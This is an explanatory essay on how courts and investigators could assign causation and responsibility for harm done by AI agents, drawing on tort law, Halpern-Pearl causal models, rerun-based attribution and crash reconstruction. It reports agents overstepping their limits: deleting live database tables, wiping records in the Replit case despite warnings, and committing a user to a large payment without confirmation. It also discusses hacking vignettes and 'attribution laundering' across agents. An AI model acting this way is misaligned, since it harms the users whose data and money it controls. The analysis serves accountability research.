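The Third Restatement drops the "substantial factor" test, according to Pharmaceutical Law & Industry Report's *Putting the But For Back into Concurrent Causation*. Under section 27 of the Restatement, if each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each is a factual cause. Both companies' agents would therefore count as causes of the lost table.

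The right outcome is less clear if nobody was at fault for the second cause. Some members of the Institute thought it unfair to make a defendant pay for harm that would have occurred without any wrongdoing. Kohn counters with the example of a nursing home that negligently fails to give its staff protective equipment. A resident dies after infected staff expose her to a virus, but a fellow resident with a brain injury had also exposed her to it. If an innocent second cause defeated the claim, the home could escape liability by blaming the other resident.

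A later part of the Third Restatement, on remedies, addresses who pays. Sebok, in *Damages*, summarizes its rules:

- If two wrongful causes operate simultaneously, both parties are liable for all or part of the damages.
- If one of two simultaneous causes is innocent, the Restatement takes no position.
- If a wrongful cause comes before an innocent one that would have done the same harm, the wrongdoer does not pay for damage that would have occurred anyway.

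If an agent wipes a disk at 2 p.m. and the disk would have failed at 3 p.m. anyway through nobody's fault, the agent's company might owe only for the lost hour of use.

The lack of a position on innocent causes could matter a great deal for agents. If the second company had taken every reasonable precaution and its agent still misread the message, that agent's deletion might count as innocent, and the careless first company could argue that the table would have been lost anyway. In *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co.* (1927), another case of two fires, the court held a railroad liable for the entire damage but stressed that nothing suggested the other fire had started naturally. It is unclear whether an agent's blameless mistake is more like a natural fire or one that a person started.

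English courts sometimes ask whether a fault made a *material contribution* to the harm. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker developed lung disease after inhaling dust from two sources, only one of which involved a breach by his employer. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from that source had contributed materially to the disease. This approach suits harm that builds up, as when several companies' agents send requests to a server until it fails. It fits less well when a single command can delete a database table.

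### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more general test, the *NESS test*, from the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a cause is a "necessary element of a sufficient set". Investigators look for a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm. A condition in the set is a cause if the rest of the set would not have been enough.

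For the first agent, the set could contain its command, its permission to delete and the existence of the table. Together these were enough to cause the loss, but the permission and the table would not have been enough without the command. The set does not have to include the second agent's command, so that command does not stop the first from counting as a cause. By the same reasoning, the second agent's command is also a cause.

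Pre-emption is harder. Joseph Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a case where Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. In the database case, the corresponding condition is that the table still existed when the second command arrived.

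Halpern agrees that this condition matters, but objects that Wright never defines "sufficient" precisely enough to explain why it belongs in the set. He thinks a proper definition needs a causal model. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern had already used such models to write a definition in the spirit of NESS, and gave conditions under which it agrees with the definition he developed with Judea Pearl.

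### Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause

Halpern and Pearl's definition has gone through several versions. The latest, from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, has three conditions. A set of events *X* is an *actual cause* of a harm if:

1. *X* and the harm both happened.
2. The harm would not have happened if *X* had been different and some set *W* of other variables had been frozen at their actual values. *W* can be empty.
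3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

In the case of the two simultaneous deletions, the first condition holds because *A*, *B* and *L* were all 1. The second fails for the first agent's command alone, because changing *A* to 0 still gives *L* = 1, whether *B* is frozen at its actual value of 1 or left free. It fails for the second agent's command alone for the same reason. Changing both commands to 0 gives *L* = 0, so the pair meets the second condition. The pair also meets the third, since neither command is a cause by itself, and is therefore the cause. Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause".

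For pre-emption, the model needs two more variables. Let *D*₁ be 1 if the first command actually deletes the table, and *D*₂ be 1 if the second does. The equations are:

- *D*₁ = *A*
- *D*₂ = *B* × (1 − *D*₁)
- *L* = max(*D*₁, *D*₂)

Both agents issued the command, so *D*₁ was 1 and *D*₂ was 0. If we change *A* to 0 and freeze *D*₂ at 0, the table survives, so the first agent's command is a cause by itself. Changing *B* to 0 makes no difference, whatever else we freeze, because the first agent has already deleted the table, so the second agent's command is neither a cause nor part of one.

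Without *D*₁ and *D*₂, the model would treat this case like the simultaneous one. The result therefore depends on which variables investigators include. Halpern considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model best describes what happened. In a lawsuit, the two companies would probably argue about whether the log proves that *D*₂ was 0.

Under the definition, someone who contributed a lot to the harm can also fail to count as a cause. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

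| Amount needed to kill the fish | Result under the definition |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company is a cause |
| 80 kg | Only company A is a cause |
| 50 kg | The two companies together are the cause |

In the middle case, company A's pollution was enough to cause the harm on its own, but company B's was not. Halpern acknowledges that the law would typically count company B as a contributor.

### Degree of responsibility

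Being a cause is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale based on how close a factor came to being a but-for cause. If at least *k* other things would have to change before the harm depended on that factor alone, its *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (*k* + 1)

In an election won 6–5, each winning vote has a degree of 1, because changing any one of them would have changed the result. In an election won 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote mattered, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. Each of the two agents that deleted the table has a degree of 1/2.

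A court could not use these degrees as shares of the damages, because they need not add up to 1. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and the six voters' degrees to 6. The degrees also fall as the number of agents rises. If ten agents had issued the same command at once, each would have a degree of 1/10, though the command would be just as destructive.

In cases of pre-emption, the degree of responsibility again depends on the details of the model. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. They give Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy 0, even though Suzy is the only cause. Halpern later showed that Suzy's degree can be 1 if the model allows Billy to throw accurately and yet not hit the bottle.

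*Degree of blame* also takes account of what someone knew. It is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations the person thought possible, weighted by their probabilities. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Courts often care more about what someone should have known, and the same calculation works with the probabilities the person should have assigned.

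### Measuring overdetermination with reruns

Investigators rarely have equations for an agent's behavior. HANSARD, the investigation design from August 2026, therefore uses reruns to estimate three quantities. The *systemic effect* of an agent is the fall in the probability of harm when investigators suppress that agent and let the others react:

*v*(*X*) = P(harm) − P(harm | *X* suppressed)

The *contingent effect* is the same difference with some other events held at their recorded values, as in Halpern's definition. The *synergy residual* compares the effect of suppressing the whole group with the sum of the effects of suppressing each member alone:

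*ρ* = (*v*(group) − sum of *v*(each member)) / *v*(group)

Suppose that suppressing both agents lowers the probability of losing the table by 0.95, while suppressing either one lowers it by only 0.02. The residual is

(0.95 − 0.02 − 0.02) / 0.95 ≈ 0.96

A residual near 1 means the group made the harm likely but no single member was decisive. If both agents had been necessary, each would have had an effect of 0.95 and the residual would have been −1.

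Sardianos and colleagues designed the residual to expose what they call *attribution laundering*, in which someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause. This would push the individual effects toward zero but also push the residual toward 1.

The contingent effect helps in some cases but not others, as this invented example shows:

| What happened | Effect of suppressing the first agent | Same effect with the second agent's part held fixed |
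|---|---|---|
| Both agents deleted the table at once | 0.02 | 0 |
| The first deleted it, and the second's command then did nothing | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| The first deleted it, and the second would have done so otherwise but never acted | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Holding the second agent's actual behavior fixed removes the backup in the last two cases. When both agents deleted the table, however, this leaves the second deletion in place, so the table would still be gone if only the first were suppressed. The test identifies the cause only if both deletions are suppressed together.

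The residual can also miss redundancy. Suppose a third agent had told the other two to delete the table. Suppressing the third agent would stop both deletions, so its effect would be 0.95, the same as the effect of suppressing all three. The residual for the three agents would be about −0.04, which would not show that two of them were interchangeable. Investigators would have to calculate the residual for that pair alone. Sardianos and colleagues say that nobody has studied the residual on such mixed structures or calibrated it. They also warn that agents duplicated for reliability look the same as agents duplicated to avoid blame.

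HANSARD uses Shapley values to divide responsibility, which would give each of the two deleting agents 0.475. Shares can be unequal when one agent had more power to prevent the harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction and neither brakes. Braking would have given the first car an 80 percent chance of stopping and the second a 40 percent chance. Their shares of responsibility are 0.64 and 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the probability of a crash even if both had braked, so neither car is responsible for it.

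### A test of a related system

HANSARD is still only a proposal, but Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, built and tested a system that also combines sealed records with Halpern's modified definition. To handle pre-emption, the system first discards commands whose effects never reached the harm. It then grades the remaining causes, giving 1/2 to each of two sufficient commands, and separately checks whether each agent broke a duty it had been given.

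The main test used over 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility with several robots, based on patterns in 42 public records of robot accidents. Each method's error was the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the correct ones. When two commands were each sufficient to cause the harm, Audita's error was 0. A method that changed one action at a time had an error of 1.0, because the harm still occurred when either command was removed alone. The error was 0.83 for Shapley values and 0.50 to 0.57 for language models that read the log. In 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita named none, while the language models always named one, even though the prompt allowed "NONE" as an answer.

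Du and Chen defined the correct answers using the same theory of causation and duty as Audita, so a perfect score mostly shows that the program applies the theory correctly. The language models were also old by the standards of 2026, which makes the results less impressive. On math problems solved by a live team of language models, again with mostly planted faults, Audita's error was 0.16, compared with 0.22 for Shapley values and 0.59 for the language-model judge.

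A high causal score is not enough to establish fault. In 600 simulated incidents, a malicious agent arranged its behavior so that an innocent agent's harmless action became a genuine cause of the harm, for example by issuing the harmful command only if the innocent agent had sent a message. The innocent agent's causal score was 1 every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable, because the agent had broken no duty.

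The study also found that computing time doubled with each additional candidate cause, and that an exact search could handle only about eight candidates within one second. An exact search over the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack would be infeasible. The study did not test HANSARD's residual.

### How people assign causation

Judges and jurors also bring intuitions about what caused a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on such intuitions in the UK and the US. In the first, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which the AI did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses, and 78 and 45 for blame.

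The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen what:

| Scenario | User's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 |

It also mattered whether the AI or the person held each role. In a third experiment, an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. The person's causal rating was 92 and the AI's was about 25, a much wider gap than when the AI was the hacker.

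Formal measures would not separate the parties in this way. If the theft required both the user's request and the AI's hacking, both were but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1. Participants may partly have disagreed about the facts, since in the first experiment they thought the losses were more likely without the user (38 out of 100) than without the AI (16). But this cannot explain why they rated the user as more of a cause when the user ordered the hacking, because in that case they thought removing either party would make about the same difference. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people consider who acted intentionally and how much freedom each party had.

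*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that Chockler and Halpern's measure was good at predicting how people divide responsibility among members of a group. Halpern cites later work suggesting that people also consider how many ways someone's action could have become decisive. But Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which no formal measure consistently matched human judgments. This is one reason HANSARD would report measurements and leave the verdict to people.

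People's causal judgments can also change when the facts do not. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. The user's rating fell, while the AI's hardly changed. In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 in a different group that read about a single AI. These were short fictional cases about one kind of crime, and the participants did not deliberate as a jury would. Still, a user's lawyer might benefit from describing an agent as a collection of components, even though the user's request would have made the same difference to the outcome either way.

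## Who counts as the competent alternative actor?

To judge whether a competent actor would have avoided the harm, a court or investigator has to imagine one in the agent's place and choose how careful it is, what it knows, and whether it is a person or a program. These choices can determine the outcome of a case before anyone runs a test.

### How courts imagine a competent actor

In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man's haystack caught fire and burned his neighbor's cottages. His lawyers argued that it would be unfair to hold him to an ordinary person's standard because he lacked normal intelligence, but the court did so anyway. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) gives two reasons for this rule. Courts cannot easily measure what a particular defendant was capable of, and an accident does the victim just as much damage if the person responsible was trying hard. Both reasons apply to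 AI agents, so a developer could hardly defend a harmful choice by showing that the model could do no better.

For skilled work, English courts ask what a competent member of the profession would do. The *Bolam test*, from a judge's direction to a jury in 1957, protects a doctor who follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. Several different practices can therefore count as competent, and a defendant only has to have followed one of them.

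Product liability compares designs instead of people. Under the American Law Institute's Third Restatement on products (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The comparator is the same product with that alternative design. For a manufacturing defect, the comparator is the product as its maker intended it, and the claimant does not need to propose a new design. Herbosch thinks this distinction fits AI poorly but sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The comparator would then be the same agent trained on adequate data, and that agent may never have existed.

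### The two questions in *Bolitho*

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) shows why finding a treatment that would have worked is not enough. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in a London hospital with breathing difficulties. Twice in one afternoon he turned white and struggled to breathe, and each time the ward sister called the senior registrar, Dr Horn, who did not come. Half an hour after the second episode, Patrick's heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died.

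The health authority admitted that Dr Horn should have come or sent a deputy. The court also found that inserting a breathing tube before the last episode would have prevented the cardiac arrest. But Dr Horn said she would not have inserted one, and the judge believed her. He therefore had to decide whether a competent doctor would have been obliged to insert one. According to *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), five experts said that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, at least after the second episode, while three said that Patrick's symptoms did not call for it. The judge considered both sides' leading experts distinguished and truthful, so he held that he could not choose between them. Patrick's mother therefore lost, and the House of Lords agreed with the judge.

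A claimant must show that a competent actor would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the harm. The claim in *Barnett*, the case of the poisoned watchman, failed on the second requirement because a competent doctor would have acted differently but too late to help. The claim in *Bolitho* failed on the first because, although different treatment would have helped, a competent doctor need not have given it.

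Under *Bolitho*, the claimant can also answer the first question in two ways. If Dr Horn would have inserted the tube, the claim would have succeeded, even if other competent doctors would not have done so. Suppose the alleged fault in the Replit case is missing documentation. If the same agent would have stopped after reading the documentation, Lemkin does not need to show what any other agent would have done. If it would have carried on regardless, he could argue that a competent actor would have stopped, though it is unclear whether courts would apply this second argument to a program's choice. Investigators have better evidence than the judge in *Bolitho*, who had to rely on the word of a doctor with an interest in the answer. They can rerun the agent with the documentation and count how often it stops.

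The *Bolam* test has an exception for expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. In *Hucks v Cole*, a doctor knew that a patient's skin infection could lead to blood poisoning but did not give penicillin. The court found negligence even though several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same. One judge said that courts must look hard at a gap in professional practice if the risk "can be easily and inexpensively avoided". The House of Lords distinguished Patrick's case partly because inserting a tube meant anesthetizing and ventilating a small child, which is itself risky.

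*The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that the test still leaves judges too little room to choose between experts. This should be less of a problem in software cases, because checking which database a test suite uses takes a few seconds and endangers nobody. A judge would have little reason to defer to developers who say that people rarely check.

### Five comparators for one incident

An AI agent has no profession and no obvious peers. Candidates for its comparator include a competent human, a typical agent, the best model available, the same agent with a safeguard, and no agent at all. The Replit rebuild by Wang and colleagues can illustrate how much the choice matters. In it, an agent fixing a search function runs the tests and deletes the live records, although a README file mentions the shared database. The illustration assumes that this really happened in 2026 and that the models Wang and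 colleagues tested made up the whole market.

| Comparator | Likely conduct | Would the records have survived? |
|---|---|---|
| Competent human developer | Might run the tests without checking the database | Depends on expert evidence about normal practice |
| Typical agent on the market | Wipes the records in about half of runs | Too close to call |
| Best model available | Leaves the records alone | Yes |
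| Same agent with a temporary test database | Runs the tests | Yes |
| No agent | Nothing happens | Yes, but the search function stays broken |

The claimant could win or lose on the same facts. In the first row, the outcome could depend on a disagreement between experts like the one in *Bolitho*, with some saying that every competent developer reads the README and others saying that running tests is routine.

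### A careful and competent human

A human comparator is the natural choice when the agent does a job that people used to do, because a database owner loses the same records whether a person or an agent deletes them. Britain has chosen a human comparator for self-driving cars. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

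The government's consultation on a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that it did not choose the average driver as the standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and because existing automated cars may already be well above it. The consultation cites research by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, in which its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles.

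When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Some critics considered it too low for machines that never tire and can react faster than people. The government answers that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that trying to impose one would delay cars that could save lives.

But "careful and competent" also lacks a clear definition. The draft principles describe it with behaviors such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. Software development has no equivalent of the driving test, so an investigator would have to rely on experts or recruit real developers.

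The British standard is also meant mainly for deciding which vehicles to allow on the road. A fleet can have fewer crashes than careful humans would and still cause one that any careful human would have avoided. The same is true of coding agents, so a good overall safety record does not show what should have happened in a particular run.

A human may also be the wrong standard for tasks that are easy for an agent. An agent can read every file in a small project in seconds, whereas a developer under pressure might reasonably skip most of them. Judging the agent by a human standard would then excuse it for missing a warning that it could have read with almost no effort.

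### Other agents

Comparing the agent with other agents avoids this problem. Abbott proposes introducing such a standard in stages, with self-driving cars as the main example. Abbott argues that suppliers now face strict liability for harm their machines cause, while people are liable only if they were careless, and that this discourages the use of machines that are safer than people. If a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would have courts ask whether the machine's act was negligent and make the supplier pay if it was. Abbott accepts that this would make it harder for victims to get compensation, but expects that fewer people would be harmed.

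Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, courts would instead judge people against the "reasonable computer". In Abbott's example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 40 miles per hour. The human driver hits the child, but the same model of car under automated control stops in about 100 feet. The human driver would be liable even if no human could have stopped in time. Exceptions would apply if no automated driver existed, the defendant could not get one, it cost too much, or there was an overriding reason to use a human. Eventually, courts would judge computers against other computers as well.

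Abbott wants courts to compare the harmful act rather than the earlier decision to use a person or a machine. Suppose an automated car is ten times safer than a human in general but only half as safe on ice, and a human driver skids on black ice. Under Abbott's approach, a court would look at the skid and find that the automated car would probably have crashed too, whereas a court that looked at the decision to drive would blame the human for not using the safer system.

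Abbott also expects a computer standard to be more objective than a human one, because computers mostly follow fixed rules and an expert can establish what a computer would have done. This reasoning works for braking distances but less well for language models, because an expert can usually establish only how often an agent would have taken a given action. That frequency can differ greatly between models given the same task.

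A "typical" agent is therefore hard to define. Suppose that agents with 60 percent of the market wipe the records in 90 percent of runs and the others never do. An agent chosen at random in proportion to sales then wipes them with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54

and the claimant loses, because a typical agent would probably have done the same. If the first group had only 40 percent of the market, the probability would be 0.36 and the claimant would win. (These figures are invented.) It would be odd for the result to depend on sales. A market average also excuses everyone if the whole industry is careless, the kind of gap in practice that the court refused to accept in *Hucks v Cole*.

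Using the best model as the comparator avoids rewarding a careless industry, but someone must decide which results make a model the best. GPT-5.6-luna seems the obvious comparator for the Replit rebuild, where it never wiped the records, but it caused harm in 18 percent of runs across all the rebuilds. A company choosing an agent in advance would have seen at most the overall results, not the results for the hazard that later mattered. The best model may also be too slow or expensive for the job, in which case Abbott's exceptions for cost and availability would apply.

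### The same agent with a safeguard

The fourth comparator resembles the reasonable alternative design in product liability. It keeps the model the same and changes something the developer or deployer controlled, so it isolates the effect of that party's decision. The temporary test database in the rebuild is one such change.

The "Reasonable Agent" standard that Yao proposes belongs here, although its name suggests an imaginary agent making better choices. It is a list of four features that a developer should build:

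- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
- It shows its sources and its uncertainty when people may rely on its advice.
- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident logs.

The main argument for the standard is that courts can apply it. A judge can check the code, logs and interface for a confirmation step without evaluating a language model's reasoning. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already require approval before some technical operations. Yao wants similar checks for actions with legal or financial consequences. A user who knowingly turns these checks off might share the blame, but a general permission to act alone would not cover everything the agent did afterward.

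A missing feature shows a breach, but it does not show that the feature would have prevented the harm. In the Davos case, a confirmation step would almost certainly have prevented it. The user, Sebastian Heyneman, told the organizers afterward that he could not pay the 24,000 francs, so he would presumably have refused if the agent had asked. (He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.) In the database case, confirmation would have worked only if the system had recognized that running the tests was dangerous, and agents in Wang and colleagues' harmful runs often failed to recognize danger.

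Asking the user for confirmation would have prevented the harm only if the user had said no. The Law Gazette describes a 1989 case in which doctors had failed to offer a pregnant woman a test. She received no compensation because the judge found that she would have followed her consultant's advice not to have it. Similarly, a user who approves every request would have approved the test run too. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests and that nobody has yet tested the standard in practice.

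This comparator's other weakness is that, after an accident, someone can always think of a safeguard that would have prevented it. The Restatement's requirement that the alternative be reasonable is therefore essential. A claimant should have to show that a careful developer would have added the safeguard before the accident, and that it would not have made the product unacceptably less useful.

### No agent at all

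Removing the agent from the counterfactual tests the decision to delegate. This suits the claim that nobody should have given any agent access to the live database. It also fits the view in *Just Strict Liability* that even a reasonable decision to delegate can wrong other people if the machine cannot perceive and act as a human would. On that view, the company should pay for the resulting harm, and the court does not need to imagine a more competent agent.

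This comparator is too broad to be a general test, because almost any harm an agent does would disappear if the agent had never run. It also leaves open who would have done the work. If a person would have fixed the search function instead, the comparison should be with that person, who might have run the same tests. If nobody would have fixed it, the claimant would have avoided the loss but also gone without the benefit of using the agent.

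Investigators should choose among the five comparators according to the alleged fault, since none is right for every claim. If the claim is that the agent performed badly, the comparator should be a competent human or another agent. If the claim is that the developer left out a protection, it should be the same agent with that protection. If the claim is that the work was unsuitable for agents, it should be whoever would otherwise have done the work. As with subgroups, investigators should name the comparator before they see any results.

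### What the comparator may know and do

If the comparator replaces the agent's judgment, it should have the same information, access, time and instructions as the agent. Otherwise, the test measures an advantage the agent never had.

The comparator is assumed to know everything the agent had read, plus whatever a competent actor would have looked up. In the database case, that includes what the README states if a competent developer would have opened it, but not the fact that the records are about to disappear. Sometimes nobody can tell what a proper check would have found. Spencer (1998), in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority*, points out that Dr Horn might have noticed something important if she had examined Patrick, and argues that courts should resolve such unknowns in the patient's favor because the doctor's absence made them unknowable.

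The comparator should also have the same permissions as the agent. If the agent could write to the live database but the comparator had read-only access, the comparison would test the effect of the permissions rather than the agent's choice. That comparison is appropriate only if the permissions are the alleged fault.

Equal time means the same deadline, not the same number of seconds. Dr Horn had half an hour between the second and third episodes, so a competent doctor would have had half an hour too. A coding agent may choose a command in two seconds, but if the task wasn't urgent, a human comparator can take an hour.

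The instructions include the system prompt, the freeze and the conversation up to that point. A developer who has read only "fix the search" is not in the same position as an agent that has just received several warnings.

Finally, the comparator should reflect what was known and available at the time of the incident. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralyzed after spinal injections in 1947. Disinfectant had apparently seeped into the anesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers, a danger nobody knew about at the time. The hospital was not liable, and Lord Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". For the real Replit incident, the comparator should therefore be an agent available in July 2025. A 2026 model is probably more capable, and its training data may even include news stories about the deletion. A separate test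 database, however, was already a familiar design, as SaaStr's surprise at not having one suggests.

### Hindsight

People find it hard to ignore an outcome they know. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked participants how likely four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, compared with 57 percent among those told that the British had won. The first group gave a Gurkha victory a 21 percent chance, compared with 38 percent among participants told that the Gurkhas had won. In a further experiment, participants who knew an outcome still overestimated its likelihood when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

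In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects findings of negligence. Of the participants who had to decide in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, 24 percent thought the risk high enough to justify it, but 57 percent of those who learned that a flood had occurred found the city negligent for not taking it. Instructions designed to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

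Experts can show a similar effect. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in cases where patients had been injured, with the same treatment described as causing either a temporary or a permanent injury. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. This effect could also distort cases that, like *Bolitho*, depend on what experts consider competent.

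These experiments suggest that investigators should not rely on telling experts to forget how the run ended. They could instead cut the run off before the harmful step, mix it with runs that ended well, and ask the experts what they would do next. This would be difficult with a famous incident such as Replit's, because many software experts would recognize it.

Investigators have to leave out hindsight for one of the two *Bolitho* questions, what a competent actor would have done, but they need it for the other, whether that action would have prevented the harm. The doctor in *Barnett* could not have been expected to diagnose arsenic poisoning at once, but the court had to know about the arsenic to conclude that the antidote would have come too late.

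### Judging an error without explaining it

Some accident researchers object to this approach. Sidney Dekker argues in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002) that a list of things people should have done describes events that never happened and does not explain why they acted as they did. People usually act in ways that make sense to them given their knowledge, goals and focus of attention. An investigator who writes "the crew should have noticed the warning" has restated the accident with hindsight without explaining why the crew missed the warning, and the next crew may miss it for the same reason.

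The objection is right about explanation, since "the agent should have checked the database" gives a developer very little to fix. But a court also has to decide who pays, and to do that it must ask what proper conduct would have changed. The but-for test cannot be applied without such counterfactuals.

Counterfactual experiments can also help explain the harmful action. If a warning alone changes the agent's choice, as it did in some of Wang and colleagues' harmful runs, the agent had probably not noticed the hazard, and an investigator can ask why the hazard was easy to miss. If the only clue was one line in a long file, a competent human might have missed it too.

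## How is it tested whether that actor would have avoided the harm?

Once a court or investigator has chosen a comparator, the next step is to establish what would have happened with that comparator in charge. The judge in *Bolitho* could only ask experts, but engineers who work on automated cars can put a simulated driver into a reconstruction of a crash and check whether it still happens.

### Reconstructing a crash

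Reconstructing a crash means working out where everyone was and how fast they were moving in the seconds before impact. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. The researchers, who all worked for the driverless taxi company Waymo, requested police reports, photographs, witness statements, surveillance video and data from event data recorders, which store a car's speed and braking just before a crash.

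An outside engineering firm used this material to work out the movements and dimensions of each vehicle and person and the timing of the traffic lights, and to produce a scaled map. Its experts did not know who would use the results or why, which helps protect against bias. Records arrived for 92 of the 107 crashes, and the firm reconstructed 91 of them.

In the simulation, an automated car's software or a model of a human driver replaces one of the people involved. The other road user moves as in the reconstruction.

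### Models of a competent driver

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation separates preventable from unpreventable collisions by simulating "a skilled and attentive human driver". If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated car should too. The simulations cover another car cutting in, the car ahead changing lanes and revealing a slower vehicle, and the car ahead braking.

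The regulation contains two driver models, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). One brakes after a fixed reaction time. Scanlon and colleagues criticize fixed reaction times because people respond faster when danger develops quickly. In experiments with a braking car ahead, average response times have ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

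Waymo's own model, NIEON, adjusts the response time to the situation. The name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, where a *conflict* is a situation that needs urgent braking or steering. The model works in five steps:

1. It takes over from the automated car when the conflict begins, at the speed the car had chosen.
2. An analyst marks when another road user first does something surprising and when the danger should be clear. The time between them is the *ramp-up time*.
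3. The response time is *a* + *b* × ramp-up time. The numbers *a* and *b* come from recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road.
4. The model then brakes. Its deceleration grows by 30 m/s² every second, up to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which takes about 0.28 seconds.
5. The simulation runs three times, with braking alone, with braking and a swerve to the left, and with braking and a swerve to the right. The best outcome counts.

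In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) add that Waymo uses a smaller *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the model responds sooner to them. They also note that a real driver has to choose one maneuver without knowing how it will end. Nobody drives as consistently as NIEON, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

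### The Chandler crashes

Scanlon and colleagues first released their results in 2022. Waymo's software replaced 39 drivers who had to respond to someone else's unexpected move:

| What happened in the simulation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driving, such as slowing early, prevented the collision | 20 |
| The car had to brake hard or swerve | 16 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind, whatever it did | 3 |

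They then tested NIEON in the 16 emergencies. NIEON avoided 10 of the collisions and removed 84 percent of the risk of serious injury, while Waymo's software avoided 12 and removed 93 percent. In three of the six collisions that NIEON did not avoid, it had not begun to brake or steer before impact. The version published by the engineering society SAE in April 2026 (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures. A difference of two crashes in 16 is weak evidence that the software reacts better than an attentive human, especially when the result comes from the software's developer.

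NIEON tests only the response to an emergency, because it takes as given everything the automated car did beforehand. The test therefore omits the effect of ordinary driving, which in these results prevented 20 of the 36 collisions that the car could have avoided, before any emergency arose. Emergency maneuvers prevented another 12.

In one of the 16 cases, this inheritance made the model do worse than the driver in the original fatal crash. The driver had been traveling just below the speed limit, but NIEON approached at the limit because Waymo's car had. NIEON could not slow down in time, and the simulated crash was slightly more dangerous than the real one.

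### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had been traveling at about 17 mph, braked as soon as the girl began to emerge from behind an SUV, and hit her at under 6 mph. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model, but the description fits NIEON.

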